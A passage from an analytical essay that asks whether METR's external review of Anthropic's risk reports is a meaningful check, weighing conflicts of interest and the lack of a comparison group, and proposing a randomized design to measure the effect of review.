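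Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot provide real oversight because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He also points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors might require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

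METR's published criticisms, especially the one about the early warning threshold, show that it can disagree with Anthropic in public. But Anthropic doesn't have to act on them, so they don't answer Gyges's point about authority. Close ties also matter for Tetlock's prediction even if METR's staff are completely honest, because authors who share an office with six reviewers will soon learn what the reviewers tend to worry about.

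### No version without a review

None of these cases includes a comparison group. To measure the effect of expecting a review, we would need risk reports by similar authors who didn't expect one, and Anthropic has published none. The sections METR didn't review can't serve as a comparison either, because their authors still expected internal criticism and may not have known which sections METR would examine. The classifier gap occurred in an area that METR didn't cover, but it began months before anyone wrote the February report.

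The texts also come from one company, which chose to write the reports, invite the reviewers and publish the results. A company that expected embarrassing reviews would be less likely to do this. Even the earliest version that METR officially reviewed was not a first draft, so its writers may already have removed many mistakes, on their own or after comments from colleagues.

No developer other than Anthropic seems to have published a risk report together with a reviewer's objections to successive versions of it. METR asked OpenAI to confirm a similar list of assumptions when it evaluated GPT-5, and its *Frontier Risk Report* covered several companies, but in those cases METR was making its own assessment.

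Anthropic could get better evidence without publishing anything confidential. Before work starts on a risk report, it could choose half the sections at random and tell the people writing them that METR will question them in detail. The other writers would expect only the usual internal comments. Experts who didn't know which writers had been told this could then count the errors in the first drafts, before any reviewer had corrected them. A single report has too few sections to give a reliable answer, so the company would have to repeat this over several years or divide the reports into many smaller judgements.
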